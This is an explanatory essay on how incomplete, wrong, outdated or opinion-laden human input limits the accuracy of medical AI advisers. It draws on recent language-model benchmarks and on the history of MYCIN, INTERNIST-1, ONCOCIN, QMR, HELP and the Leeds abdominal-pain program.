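# How human-supplied information limits the reliability of AI advisers

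## How an AI adviser gets its facts and how they go wrong

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends a judgement or an action, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Medicine has had such systems since the 1970s. The early ones were expert systems, programs that reason from rules or disease profiles written by human specialists. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antibiotics. Most current advisers are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Some now work as agents, taking several steps by themselves, such as searching a record, asking questions or ordering tests.

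Every AI adviser works from its context, which is all the information it has about the case when it answers. For most of the history of AI advisers, people have supplied this context by observing the facts, selecting them, putting them into words and entering them. People who report an adviser's accuracy seldom mention this work, which is called input curation.

Few people would deny that an AI adviser can reason well and still give bad advice because of what people told it or failed to tell it. It is harder to establish how often this happens and how much it matters compared with other causes of bad advice. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine, and how far it applies to other fields is an open question.

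### From the patient's body to the advice

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but representative case of a 41-year-old woman whose headache peaked within seconds. Such a sudden onset is a warning sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. She tells an online triage tool only that she has had a headache since yesterday, and the tool doesn't prompt her to describe how it began. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up.

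The sudden onset has to pass through six steps before it can affect what happens to her. First, she has to notice it, which depends on her own attention. (Only a doctor or a test can pick up some other facts, such as a heart murmur.) Second, she has to mention it, which depends on both her and whoever is asking the questions. Third, someone has to write it down. She does this herself with a chatbot, but in a clinic a doctor or nurse decides what goes into the electronic health record, the computer file of a patient's notes, test results, prescriptions and diagnoses. Fourth, a person or software retrieves part of that record and puts it into the adviser's context, and some agents now choose what to retrieve themselves. Fifth, the adviser reasons. Sixth, the patient or the doctor has to act on the advice. This last step is called uptake, and it covers whether the person who receives the advice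 notices, understands and follows it.

The adviser's developers fully control only its reasoning, and the facts it receives are not a random sample. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013), a technical paper on a diagnostic system for internal medicine, lists what determines which findings a doctor observes: the patient's first complaint, the doctor's own beliefs, and the cost and danger of each test. A doctor who suspects migraine asks about migraine symptoms, so the suspicion shapes the information the adviser receives.

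### Four kinds of input failure

An omission is a relevant fact missing from the context, such as when a headache began. A false entry is something in the context that is untrue, such as a penicillin allergy that belongs to another patient. An outdated entry was once true but no longer is, such as a medication list that still includes a blood thinner the doctor stopped last month. Steering is a shift in the adviser's answer caused by an opinion in its context. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from early work on ChatGPT, in which a remark that the patient was "anxious about her symptoms" could tilt the answer towards a psychological cause.

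People who study medical records have long had terms for most of these problems. Terry, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *A basic model for assessing primary health care electronic medical record data*, assess records for completeness, correctness and currency, which roughly mean freedom from omissions, false entries and outdated entries. Their list doesn't include steering. A record can state a doctor's opinion accurately and still mislead the adviser.

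Two parts of the same medical record may also disagree. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared the drugs that clinicians mentioned in their notes with those in the record's structured medication history. Across 27,552 entries, only 16.7% matched exactly at the same visit. Some of the mismatches come from different names for related drugs and from delays in recording, so the mismatch rate is not an error rate. But an adviser that receives only the structured history will often start from different facts than one that receives only the notes.

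Omissions are the hardest of the four to catch because they leave nothing on the page to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment outside medicine in which language models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models scored 86 to 99.5 out of 100 at finding inserted text, and did on average 57% worse at finding deletions. They had the original to compare against, whereas in a clinic the record can only be checked against the patient. Models also miss false entries when nobody has told them to look for any. Sivanathan and colleagues cite tests in which models built their reasoning around an invented laboratory value, physical sign or diagnosis in 50% to 82% of cases.

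Wording can make an AI adviser less accurate even when the facts stay the same. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), 12 openly available models were about ten percentage points less accurate when the same cases were retold in a patient's voice instead of a clinician's.

### The same arithmetic with different facts

A small calculation shows how much an omission can change sound advice. Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. Finding A multiplies the odds by 3. Finding B multiplies them by 6 if present and by 0.5 if absent. The adviser can multiply the factors for A and B together because A makes B neither more nor less likely, both among people who have the condition and among people who don't. The patient has both findings.

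| What the adviser works from | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/9 × 3 × 6 = 2 | 67% |
| A, with B left out | 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 | 25% |
| A, with silence about B read as absence | 1/9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1/6 | 14% |

The reasoning is the same in all three cases, and the multiplication is correct. Yet a doctor who treats whenever the condition is more likely than not would treat this patient only in the first case.

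If the adviser has been told A and nothing about B, which of the two lower figures is right depends on why nobody mentioned B. Peot and Shachter (2013), in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, analyzed this problem for expert systems, which they thought were wrong to give unreported findings no weight. If a doctor asks "What is bothering you today?" and the patient answers "I have a rash", the patient probably doesn't also have crushing chest pain, because they would have mentioned it. If the doctor asks only "Do you have a rash?", a yes gives no such evidence about chest pain.

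Their correction needs two numbers. The first, *r*, is the chance that a person reports the finding when it is present, and the second, *b*, is how many times more likely they are to report it when it is present than when it is absent. Silence multiplies the odds that the finding is present by *b*(1 − *r*)/(*b* − *r*). With *r* at 0.95 and *b* at 5, that is about 0.06, so silence nearly rules the finding out. As *r* falls towards zero, the factor approaches 1, and silence is no evidence either way. When Peot and Shachter tried the method on a hand surgeon's expert system for compressed nerves, the probabilities of the competing disorders fell more than tenfold.

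Their formula also gives the correct probability in the example above. Here *b* is still 5, and B is assumed to occur in 6 of every 11 patients with the condition and 1 of every 11 without it, which yields the factors of 6 and 0.5. The correct probability is 16% if this patient would mention B nine times in ten if she had it, but 24% if she would mention it only two times in ten. The adviser therefore needs some idea of who was asked what, which a pasted summary often leaves out.

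An AI adviser that assumes missing facts are normal can underestimate a patient's risk. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) built 1,200 synthetic emergency cases to test a system that sorts patients into risk categories. When the system asked about missing facts that could change the category, it was right 99.4% of the time. When it treated missing facts as normal, it was right 91.2% of the time and put about one patient in twelve in too low a category. The notes were artificial, as was the clinician who answered the system's questions. Vera Zúñiga also checked 584 published reports of real cases and found that the documented facts were enough to settle the category in only 52% of them. For a common chest-pain score, the share was 13%.

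### Other explanations for bad advice

An AI medical adviser can fail for four main reasons other than bad input. It may lack the medical knowledge, or have the knowledge but reason poorly with it. Users may fail to act on good advice. Or the system may fit so badly into the working day that nobody consults it, which is a large part of what happened to MYCIN.

An evaluator can find out why an AI adviser failed by changing one thing at a time. If the same adviser answers correctly when given the complete facts of the case, its knowledge and reasoning were good enough and the original input was the problem. If it is still wrong, the evaluator can ask it separately for the medical fact it needed. The fault is probably in its reasoning if it gets that fact right, and in its knowledge if it doesn't. If the program showed good advice but the decision was still bad, the problem was in how people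 used the advice. Usage logs will show whether anyone opened the program.

Of the rival explanations for bad advice, missing knowledge looks like the weakest for recent models. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 on 79 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. The model named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases at triage, when the record contained the least information, and in 79.7% by the time of admission to a ward or intensive care. Two experienced doctors working from the same records scored lower at every stage. The model and the patients were the same throughout, so the 14-point rise suggests that the fuller record improved the diagnoses.

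Poor reasoning is harder to dismiss as a cause of errors. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a comparison of 11 models in which most of the remaining errors came from reasoning about causes and time rather than from gaps in knowledge. Such errors can be hard to separate from errors in the input. If a model mishandles dates, a correctly dated old prescription can cause the same mistake as an outdated entry. Similarly, when a person leaves out information and the adviser treats the omission as evidence that there was nothing to report, the error is partly the adviser's.

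Another plausible reason AI advice fails to help is that people don't use it, even when the AI has the facts it needs. On six written cases that Brodeur and colleagues took from an earlier study, GPT-4 alone had scored 92%, doctors using GPT-4 76%, and doctors without it 74%. The doctors had the whole case, so missing facts can't explain why GPT-4 helped them so little. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that compares what is lost when people describe a case to a chatbot with what is lost when they use its advice. It gave 1,298 members of the British public a written medical scenario each and, in three of the four groups, a chatbot to consult. When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, they did so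 66% to 73% of the time. The participants' own final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

So about 26 points were lost as people gave the models information, and at least 34 as they took in the answers. The split is rough because the models sometimes misread what people had told them. All three models are also now old. Still, in this experiment bad input accounted for less of the loss than poor uptake of the models' answers.

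### Why complete written cases hide the problem

Most tests of medical AI give the model a finished case. Someone who already knew the diagnosis has taken the history, picked out the relevant findings and noted which absent findings matter. Missing information cannot lower the score on such a test, because the author has already filled the gaps. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, an article on the published version of the o1 study, also reports that medical benchmarks rely on clinicians to curate and "clean up" the cases. Adding more cases of the same kind doesn't help. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the general point that a system's performance on the recorded variables, however good, cannot establish that they include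 the necessary ones.

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of missing information by hiding one type at a time from an older model, Llama 3.3. The model's accuracy fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging and 7.2 without symptoms.

In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) made models collect the facts themselves. They turned 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. It can question a simulated patient, who answers only what it asks, or request a test and receive the result the real doctors obtained. It must give a diagnosis within 50 turns. All seven models were also given the complete cases, and they scored 25 to 37 percentage points higher that way. GPT-6 Luna ranked first on the complete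 cases, with 83.9%, but third when it had to collect the facts, with 47.4%.

The researchers then gave every model the questions and answers collected by GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate model in the consultations. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0% with no change to the model. But every model still scored 10 to 28 percentage points lower than it had on the complete cases, so GLM had missed information too.

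The gap can be read as an estimate of how much human curation adds to a benchmark score, though it is probably too high. Real patients volunteer more than this simulated one, the complete file can contain a test result that reveals the diagnosis, and the seven models did not include the largest reasoning systems. Stronger models may lose much less. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), where the model also has to ask for the information it needs, Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of 333 tasks but met all the criteria, including the required questions and clinical actions, in only 29.4%.

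Testing an adviser on complete cases also cannot show whether it recognises that something is missing. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test of this ability with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the testers cut the history to a fifth of the original content, the share of cases in which the models recognised that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

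## Why doctors did not use MYCIN and INTERNIST-1

MYCIN, the Stanford antibiotic program, and INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh expert system from the same era that diagnosed diseases across internal medicine, both did well on difficult written cases. Neither became part of routine care. People usually blame the time spent on data entry, because a doctor had to type in dozens of facts before either program could help. That explanation doesn't address whether the facts were complete and correct.

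### How MYCIN decided what to ask

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of about 500 rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical one: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is a bacterium called *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

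MYCIN worked backwards through these rules, a method called backward chaining. It started with a goal, such as identifying the organism, and retrieved every rule whose conclusion bore on that goal. The rule above required the organism's shape. If the shape had not been established, finding it became a new goal, and the program searched for other rules that could determine it. If those rules failed, it prompted the user. If the user didn't know, it skipped the rule. This method kept the questions relevant, since nearly all of them concerned a rule that MYCIN was evaluating.

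MYCIN also controlled when doctors could enter each fact, so a doctor who knew the crucial one had to wait for the program to ask for it. The builders chose this design because letting doctors begin by describing the patient would have required the program to understand ordinary English, which they thought was too hard a problem to take on. Backward chaining needed only answers of one or two words. The builders conceded in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a later chapter on the project, that this was a poor choice for users. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, built an extension called BAOBAB to accept an opening description, but it never worked well enough to include.

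The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* illustrates the wait involved in a consultation, which ran to 43 numbered questions. It concerned a real patient, a 34-year-old man whom Stanford doctors had treated for meningitis in January 1977 without MYCIN. The user typed in the answers by hand, and many were laboratory results, such as the protein and sugar in the patient's spinal fluid.

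The man was also a burn patient. Burns often become infected with *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that many common antibiotics do not kill. A doctor presenting the case to a colleague would probably have mentioned the burns in the first sentence, but the user could report them only at question 39, after questions about tuberculosis, salivary glands, crowded housing and ear infections. When the user asked why MYCIN was asking about burns, it displayed a rule that serious burns are evidence, with a strength of 0.5, that *Pseudomonas* may be causing the infection. The user typed yes, and MYCIN added *Pseudomonas* to a list of four bacteria that the treatment had to cover. It recommended ampicillin and gentamicin.

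The late question probably did not harm the advice. MYCIN still received the fact, and two other rules had pointed to *Pseudomonas* without it, one about infections caught in hospital and one that used the patient's white cell count.

More troubling, the user said no when MYCIN asked at question 19 whether the patient had any skin lesions or rash, but confirmed twenty questions later that the patient was a burn patient. The user may have thought question 19 meant the rash that some kinds of meningitis cause, or the burns may have healed. In either case, MYCIN stored only a no. The user could type free text with a COMMENT command, but it went to the developers and had no effect on the case.

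### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with human prescribers. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten hard-to-diagnose meningitis patients from a county hospital's records. The researchers ran MYCIN on detailed summaries of the cases, which covered the history, examination, laboratory results and hospital stay up to the start of treatment. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a trainee specialist, a junior doctor and a medical student. The treatment the patient had actually received made a tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

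The raters found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them scored 62.5%. The treatment the patients had received scored 57.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN covered every treatable organism. Its lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, and there were only ten cases, so the result is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them.

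Like most later tests of medical AI, this test of MYCIN used finished cases. It measured how well MYCIN reasoned from good information, but not how well it would have performed with a tired doctor entering the information.

Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN could handle some missing information. In one case, an important clue to meningococcal meningitis was purpura, purple spots under the skin. They said MYCIN would have treated for that infection even if a doctor had overlooked the spots, because the patient's age and spinal fluid also pointed to it. In the tuberculosis case, the subtle clue was that the patient had had symptoms such as headache for one week before admission. Someone had to ask the patient or the family to get that into the chart. The researchers did not rerun the cases with findings removed, so they could not say how many missing findings MYCIN could have handled.

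### Why its builders never took it to the wards

Doctors never tried MYCIN in their daily work because its builders never asked them to. By the late 1970s the program was fully operational, and a clinical test would have taken fairly little extra effort. The builders held back because they expected doctors to find it unacceptable, for several reasons given in their own account.

Time was a major reason doctors did not use MYCIN. A doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. The team considered linking MYCIN to those computers but lacked the resources, and the research computer that ran MYCIN could not have given doctors a reliable service anyway. A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour, partly because users had to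 wait between questions when the research computer was busy. Getting laboratory data automatically would not have removed those waits.

The builders also doubted that doctors wanted the help, because most seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. A doctor who feels no need for advice will not spend even five minutes getting it. The 1979 comparison suggests that doctors had less reason to be satisfied than they thought. The patients' own doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues acknowledged, however, that covering many organisms until the laboratory reports back can be prudent.

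MYCIN needed more knowledge of other infections just as two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money to extend it was hard to find. The team had also lost enthusiasm for testing a program whose design they now wanted to replace, and they stopped active work on it in late 1978. Within five years a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's knowledge was badly out of date.

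The builders thought they could have ignored the gaps in knowledge, the shortage of money and their own waning interest if doctors had been likely to accept the program. Their view deserves weight because they made the decision. But they wrote this after moving on to a new system designed around the practical obstacles to doctors' acceptance, which may have made those obstacles seem more important in hindsight.

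### ONCOCIN and the form doctors already had to fill in

The new system was ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for patients enrolled in experimental treatment plans. It went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. The clinic's doctors already had to fill in a paper flow sheet at each visit, recording the patient's results and treatment. ONCOCIN put the same sheet on a screen. Doctors completed it in 5 to 7 minutes instead of filling in the paper version, so getting advice took them little or no extra time. They needed only half an hour of training. While the doctor typed, a separate program worked out a treatment plan, which was usually ready by the time the doctor finished.

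ONCOCIN also gave doctors control they had lacked with MYCIN. They could fill in the sheet in any order and leave everything blank except the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiotherapy. An early version interrupted them with questions that were not on the sheet. This annoyed the doctors, so the team moved the questions to a later part of the sheet and made answering them optional.

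Letting doctors skip questions makes a form faster to fill in, but it also makes omissions easier. The ONCOCIN team knew this and was studying whether doctors recorded data more completely and accurately with the program than on paper. One popular addition, printing the progress note that doctors would otherwise have dictated, probably helped. The note could be only as good as the entries, so doctors had their own reason to enter the facts properly.

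Even so, a quick form was not enough to keep the files current. At first ONCOCIN was available on only three mornings a week, and the team had continuing trouble updating the computer records of patients who came at other times. The team solved this by making the system available whenever one of those patients had an appointment. It also relied on a data manager, whose duties included making sure that the records were current. Looking after the system's input was now part of someone's job, whereas MYCIN's design had left it to each doctor.

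Doctors in one clinic were willing to supply facts to ONCOCIN on these terms, but it covered few patients and a handful of cancers, so its use there does not show that expert systems like it would have spread.

### INTERNIST-1 and its vocabulary

INTERNIST-1 let the user enter information before it asked questions. It stored its knowledge as disease profiles, each listing the findings (symptoms, signs and test results) that doctors had reported in patients with that disease. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) described a program with more than 500 profiles and a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings, which later grew to about 5,000.

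Each finding in a disease's profile had two numbers. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding suggested the disease. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease had it. Each finding also had a third number, its import, which did not depend on the disease and reflected how important it was to explain the finding. The program converted these numbers into points for or against each disease.

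| Number | Finding present and in the profile (evoking strength) | Finding in the profile but absent (frequency) | Finding present but not in the profile (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, for example, a history of chronic alcoholism had an evoking strength of 2 and a frequency of 4. If the user entered it as present, the disease gained 10 points, and if the user entered it as absent, the disease lost 15. If the user entered nothing, the score did not change, and the program might prompt the user for it later. INTERNIST-1 accepted a diagnosis when it was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest competing explanation for the same findings. One missing answer worth this many points would seldom change the outcome, but four or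 five could.

Entering a case into INTERNIST-1 took a lot of work. In one published case of liver disease, the user typed in 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent before the program asked its first question. Each had to be in the program's own wording, such as "CHEST PAIN LATERAL EXACERBATION WITH BREATHING". *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) puts the usual time for a case at 60 to 90 minutes, including translating it into the program's vocabulary, typing it in and watching the program slowly work through it. Few doctors could have tried the program anyway, because it ran on a research computer at Stanford and an account required support from a federal grant.

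Even a careful doctor who spent the full 90 minutes had to omit information that mattered, because INTERNIST-1 could not represent the order of events. Miller illustrates this with two patients. One has appendicitis, with pain around the navel, then pain in the lower right abdomen some hours later, then fever. The other has Crohn's disease, a long-term inflammation of the bowel, with fever and lasting pain in the lower right abdomen, followed later by pain around the navel. Their entries would be identical except that one would list "acute" abdominal pain and the other "chronic".

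Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, after excluding 23 others because the program had no profile for at least one of the diagnoses. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, compared with 28 for the hospital's own doctors and 35 for the experts the journal had invited to discuss the cases. The program's most serious fault was in its reasoning, which attributed a finding to the wrong cause six times. But some failures began with the form of the input, including one in which the program could not take account of how low a patient's potassium had fallen.

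INTERNIST-1's builders concluded that it was not yet reliable enough for clinical use, so they would not have wanted it on the wards in 1982 even if a doctor could have entered a case in five minutes.

### The Greek Oracle and Quick Medical Reference

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that few doctors had accepted diagnostic programs partly because the early developers had been too ambitious about what such programs should do. In the Greek Oracle model, a doctor with a difficult case turns to the computer, answers its questions and otherwise defers to it. Shortliffe (1991), in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed, although the description fitted MYCIN, which was largely his own work. He said the model made poor use of doctors' skill as observers and gave them too little control over how to apply the program's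 knowledge to a case.

Both faults would remain even if the computer responded instantly. A doctor at the bedside notices things that no list of questions anticipates and has a sense of which ones matter. INTERNIST-1 at least let doctors enter what they had noticed, but it then chose the questions and the line of enquiry. Miller had also come to think that few doctors needed what it offered. A doctor who is stuck on a case can usually still do some of the diagnosis and wants help with only part of it.

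Miller and his colleagues built Quick Medical Reference (QMR) to save doctors time. They moved INTERNIST-1's disease profiles to a personal computer and added tools that took between a few seconds and a few minutes to use. A doctor could look up the most common findings in a disease, or enter a few findings and see which diseases matched. Fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count produced 135 ranked possibilities, headed by subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. Entering only four findings was quick, but it left the doctor to do most of the narrowing down.

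With another tool, the doctor named a suspected diagnosis, and QMR listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the useful findings that nobody had mentioned yet. The third list was a check for omissions, which the doctor could follow up by examining the patient again.

QMR went on sale in the early 1990s and is no longer on the market. When the team taught it at meetings of the American College of Physicians, capable doctors would not use it productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. They first had to try it on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Miller guesses that sales faltered because the company that bought QMR did not train its customers well enough. QMR had cut the time for a query from more than an hour to minutes and still failed to last, so data entry was probably not the whole problem.

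### HELP and the hospital's own data

HELP, the main clinical computer system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, had been used in patient care since 1975. Unlike MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, it received laboratory results automatically. *Decision Support in Medicine* (Haug, Gardner and colleagues, 1994) describes programs that ran in the background, compared each new result with set criteria and alerted staff when something was wrong, without anyone having to start a consultation.

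One of these programs checked for ten dangerous laboratory abnormalities, such as very low potassium. In the first version, a yellow light flashed on the ward until someone responded. Nurses preferred a later version, which showed the warning when anyone opened the patient's results. The share of patients with these abnormalities who received appropriate treatment rose from 50.8% before the alerts to 62.5% afterwards. MYCIN had relied on doctors to enter laboratory results, whereas this program alerted doctors to results that had gone unread, sometimes for hours.

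A second program identified patients whose operations called for preventive antibiotics and produced a reminder sticker for the chart. In the second half of 1985, before the reminders, 40% of these patients got antibiotics within the recommended two hours before surgery. A year later 58% did, and wound infections in the group fell from 1.8% to 0.9%. Both comparisons are between an earlier and a later period, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. But infection rates did not change significantly among patients for whom the program recommended no antibiotic, so a general improvement in surgery is a less likely explanation.

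The hospital's antibiotic adviser did nearly the same job as MYCIN. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection Using Computer Decision-Support*, an early study of it, found that doctors ordered a suitable drug within 12 hours of taking a culture more often when they had the program. Of the doctors who used it, 85% said it improved their choice of antibiotic. Evans and colleagues (1998) described a fuller version, used for critically ill patients, in *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents*. According to Relias Media's summary of that study, the program could draw on patient records, X-ray reports, laboratory and microbiology results, allergies, data on how the body handles each drug, and the hospital's own figures on which bacteria resisted which antibiotics. Doctors placed their orders through the same computer.

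Relias Media's *Computer Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* reports that the adviser stayed in use after the research ended, and that some of its developers later built a commercial product. So an adviser on MYCIN's subject could become an ordinary part of hospital work when doctors did not have to retype the facts.

HELP had other advantages that MYCIN lacked, so automatic data alone can't explain its success. It could warn a doctor before the doctor thought to ask, it ran on terminals that staff already used all day, and its developers worked in the hospital and kept maintaining it. HELP also still depended on human input. An allergy was in the computer because somebody had asked the patient and typed the answer, and a mistake made then would reach the adviser as easily as a correct entry.

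### Was data entry to blame?

The post *MYCIN was never used* reproduces an objection from Luke Oakden-Rayner, who has worked on medical applications of AI. He argues that MYCIN automated the wrong step. A doctor spends most of a consultation listening, examining and ordering tests, and then picks an antibiotic in seconds, so automating that choice saves almost no time. He rejects the standard explanation for MYCIN's failure, which is that it needed slow manual entry and that hospitals in the 1970s lacked the computers to do better. Hospitals solved those problems long ago, he argues, yet doctors still don't use MYCIN or almost any of its successors.

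MYCIN is weak evidence for the objection. Its knowledge was out of date by the early 1980s, so no hospital would have connected it to modern records, however easy that became. The HELP adviser is a better test, and doctors did use it. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, thought it had become misleading to complain that no diagnostic system was in widespread use. The complaint was true of any single system, but diagnostic programs as a group, many of them simple, were widely used by then.

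The problem of data entry was also only partly solved. Hospital computers could pass on a potassium level because the laboratory had stored it as a labelled number. Most of what INTERNIST-1 and QMR needed, such as where the abdomen was tender or what the patient had been drinking, was recorded in free text or not at all. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, complained that MYCIN and similar programs "patronised their users" and could not use existing data. He said that linking an adviser to patient records works only if the records use a controlled vocabulary. He also thought developers had asked for too much data, since most findings make no difference to the decision. The Leeds program for abdominal pain needed only 55 findings.

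Oakden-Rayner's point about time is stronger, but saving time is not the only reason to want advice. The patients' own doctors may have taken seconds to choose the prescriptions that Yu and colleagues collected, but 42.5% of the ratings those prescriptions received were unfavourable. MYCIN's value would have been in better prescriptions, but doctors didn't think theirs needed improving, as the builders had feared.

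Wyatt gives two further reasons for failure, neither related to input. The first is the choice of task. In a review of randomised trials, advice on treatment or prevention improved medical practice in 33 of 45 trials, while advice on diagnosis did so in only one of five. When doctors in another study searched the medical literature, 41% of their queries were about treatment and 6% about diagnosis. The second reason is that the adviser may be aimed at a problem that advice can't fix. An expert system for patients with chest pain hardly helped one emergency department, because the delays there came mostly from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit.

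On this evidence, the time needed to enter a case was enough to keep MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 out of a busy clinic, even if the programs had been good enough and doctors had wanted them. But entry time alone does not explain which programs succeeded. QMR was quick but did not last, and the chest pain adviser failed because of a lack of beds. ONCOCIN and HELP found regular users, and both combined easy input with a task that the staff already had to do.

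The early systems provide surprisingly little evidence about the quality of the information entered, as opposed to the effort of entering it. The main tests of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 used summaries or published cases that other people had prepared carefully, and neither test measured how often a doctor at a terminal would omit a finding or enter a wrong one. There are only a few signs of trouble: the burn patient with no skin lesions, the illness whose sequence INTERNIST-1 could not store, and the ONCOCIN files that were out of date. In each case someone had entered the data, but the information was still incomplete, ambiguous or outdated.

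Reducing the effort of entering information can even lower the quality of that information. MYCIN's long list of questions was tedious, but it made the user consider tuberculosis, burns and a removed spleen even if they hadn't come to mind, and the program recorded negative answers explicitly. A program that reads the existing record spares the doctor those questions, but if the record doesn't mention burns, the program has to guess whether the patient had none or nobody recorded them. Some recent systems, including one from Microsoft, have gone back to choosing their own questions.

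## Computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain in British hospitals

The Leeds program for abdominal pain was much simpler than MYCIN or INTERNIST-1, but hospitals tested it on thousands of their own patients. Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built it for people who come to hospital with abdominal pain that began within the past week. A doctor recorded the history and examination on a structured form, which listed the findings to ask about and look for. The program then estimated the probability of each of seven possible explanations. In some later trials one group of doctors had only the form, so the results give some idea of what more careful observation achieves without computer advice.

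### How the form fed the calculation

Six of the seven explanations were specific diseases, such as appendicitis and a blocked small bowel. The seventh was non-specific abdominal pain, meaning that doctors found no cause that needed an operation. The program used Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of each explanation by a factor for each finding. The factors came from a database of earlier patients' records, which by the mid-1980s covered 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

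Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, credits de Dombal's team with unusual care over the input. The team checked how consistently doctors interpreted each item considered for the form, dropped those they interpreted quite differently, and wrote exact definitions for the rest. When the team replaced the frequencies taken from real patients with doctors' estimates, the program became significantly less accurate.

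### The first trial in Leeds

The team tested the program on 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit in Leeds between January and December 1971. They gave it the findings that the registrar, a surgeon still in specialist training, had collected on first seeing the patient. The doctors treating the patient did not see the program's answer. The program gave the highest probability to the correct diagnosis in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor on each case was right in 79.6%, and the registrars in 77.0%.

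The comparison with the registrars is the most revealing, because the program worked from the facts they had collected. The registrars had also seen and heard the patients, yet the program did almost 15 points better. In this unit, then, the registrars recorded good enough information but drew weaker conclusions from it than they could have. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors recognised 75. The program wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, while the senior doctors did so in 27, many of whom had an unnecessary operation.

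The program depended on the doctors agreeing about their findings. In two cases they could not agree, so nobody could enter the patient's data. The researchers counted both cases as failures of the program, along with eight patients whose conditions were not on its list. The researchers had excluded a two-week-old baby and an unconscious patient from the start because neither could give a history.

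In 1974 the team reported that the doctors' own diagnoses had improved during the trial and slipped back after it ended. Taking part had evidently helped them. The cause could have been the form, feedback on their diagnoses, or knowing that someone was checking. De Dombal and others designed part of the next large study to distinguish between some of these explanations.

### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

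Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, reported on eight centres from Sunderland to Brighton, with more than 250 doctors. They compared 4,075 patients seen before the hospitals installed the diagnostic system with 12,662 seen afterwards. Their main measure was how often the diagnosis made by the first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, matched the diagnosis at discharge. This rose from 45.6% to 65.3%.

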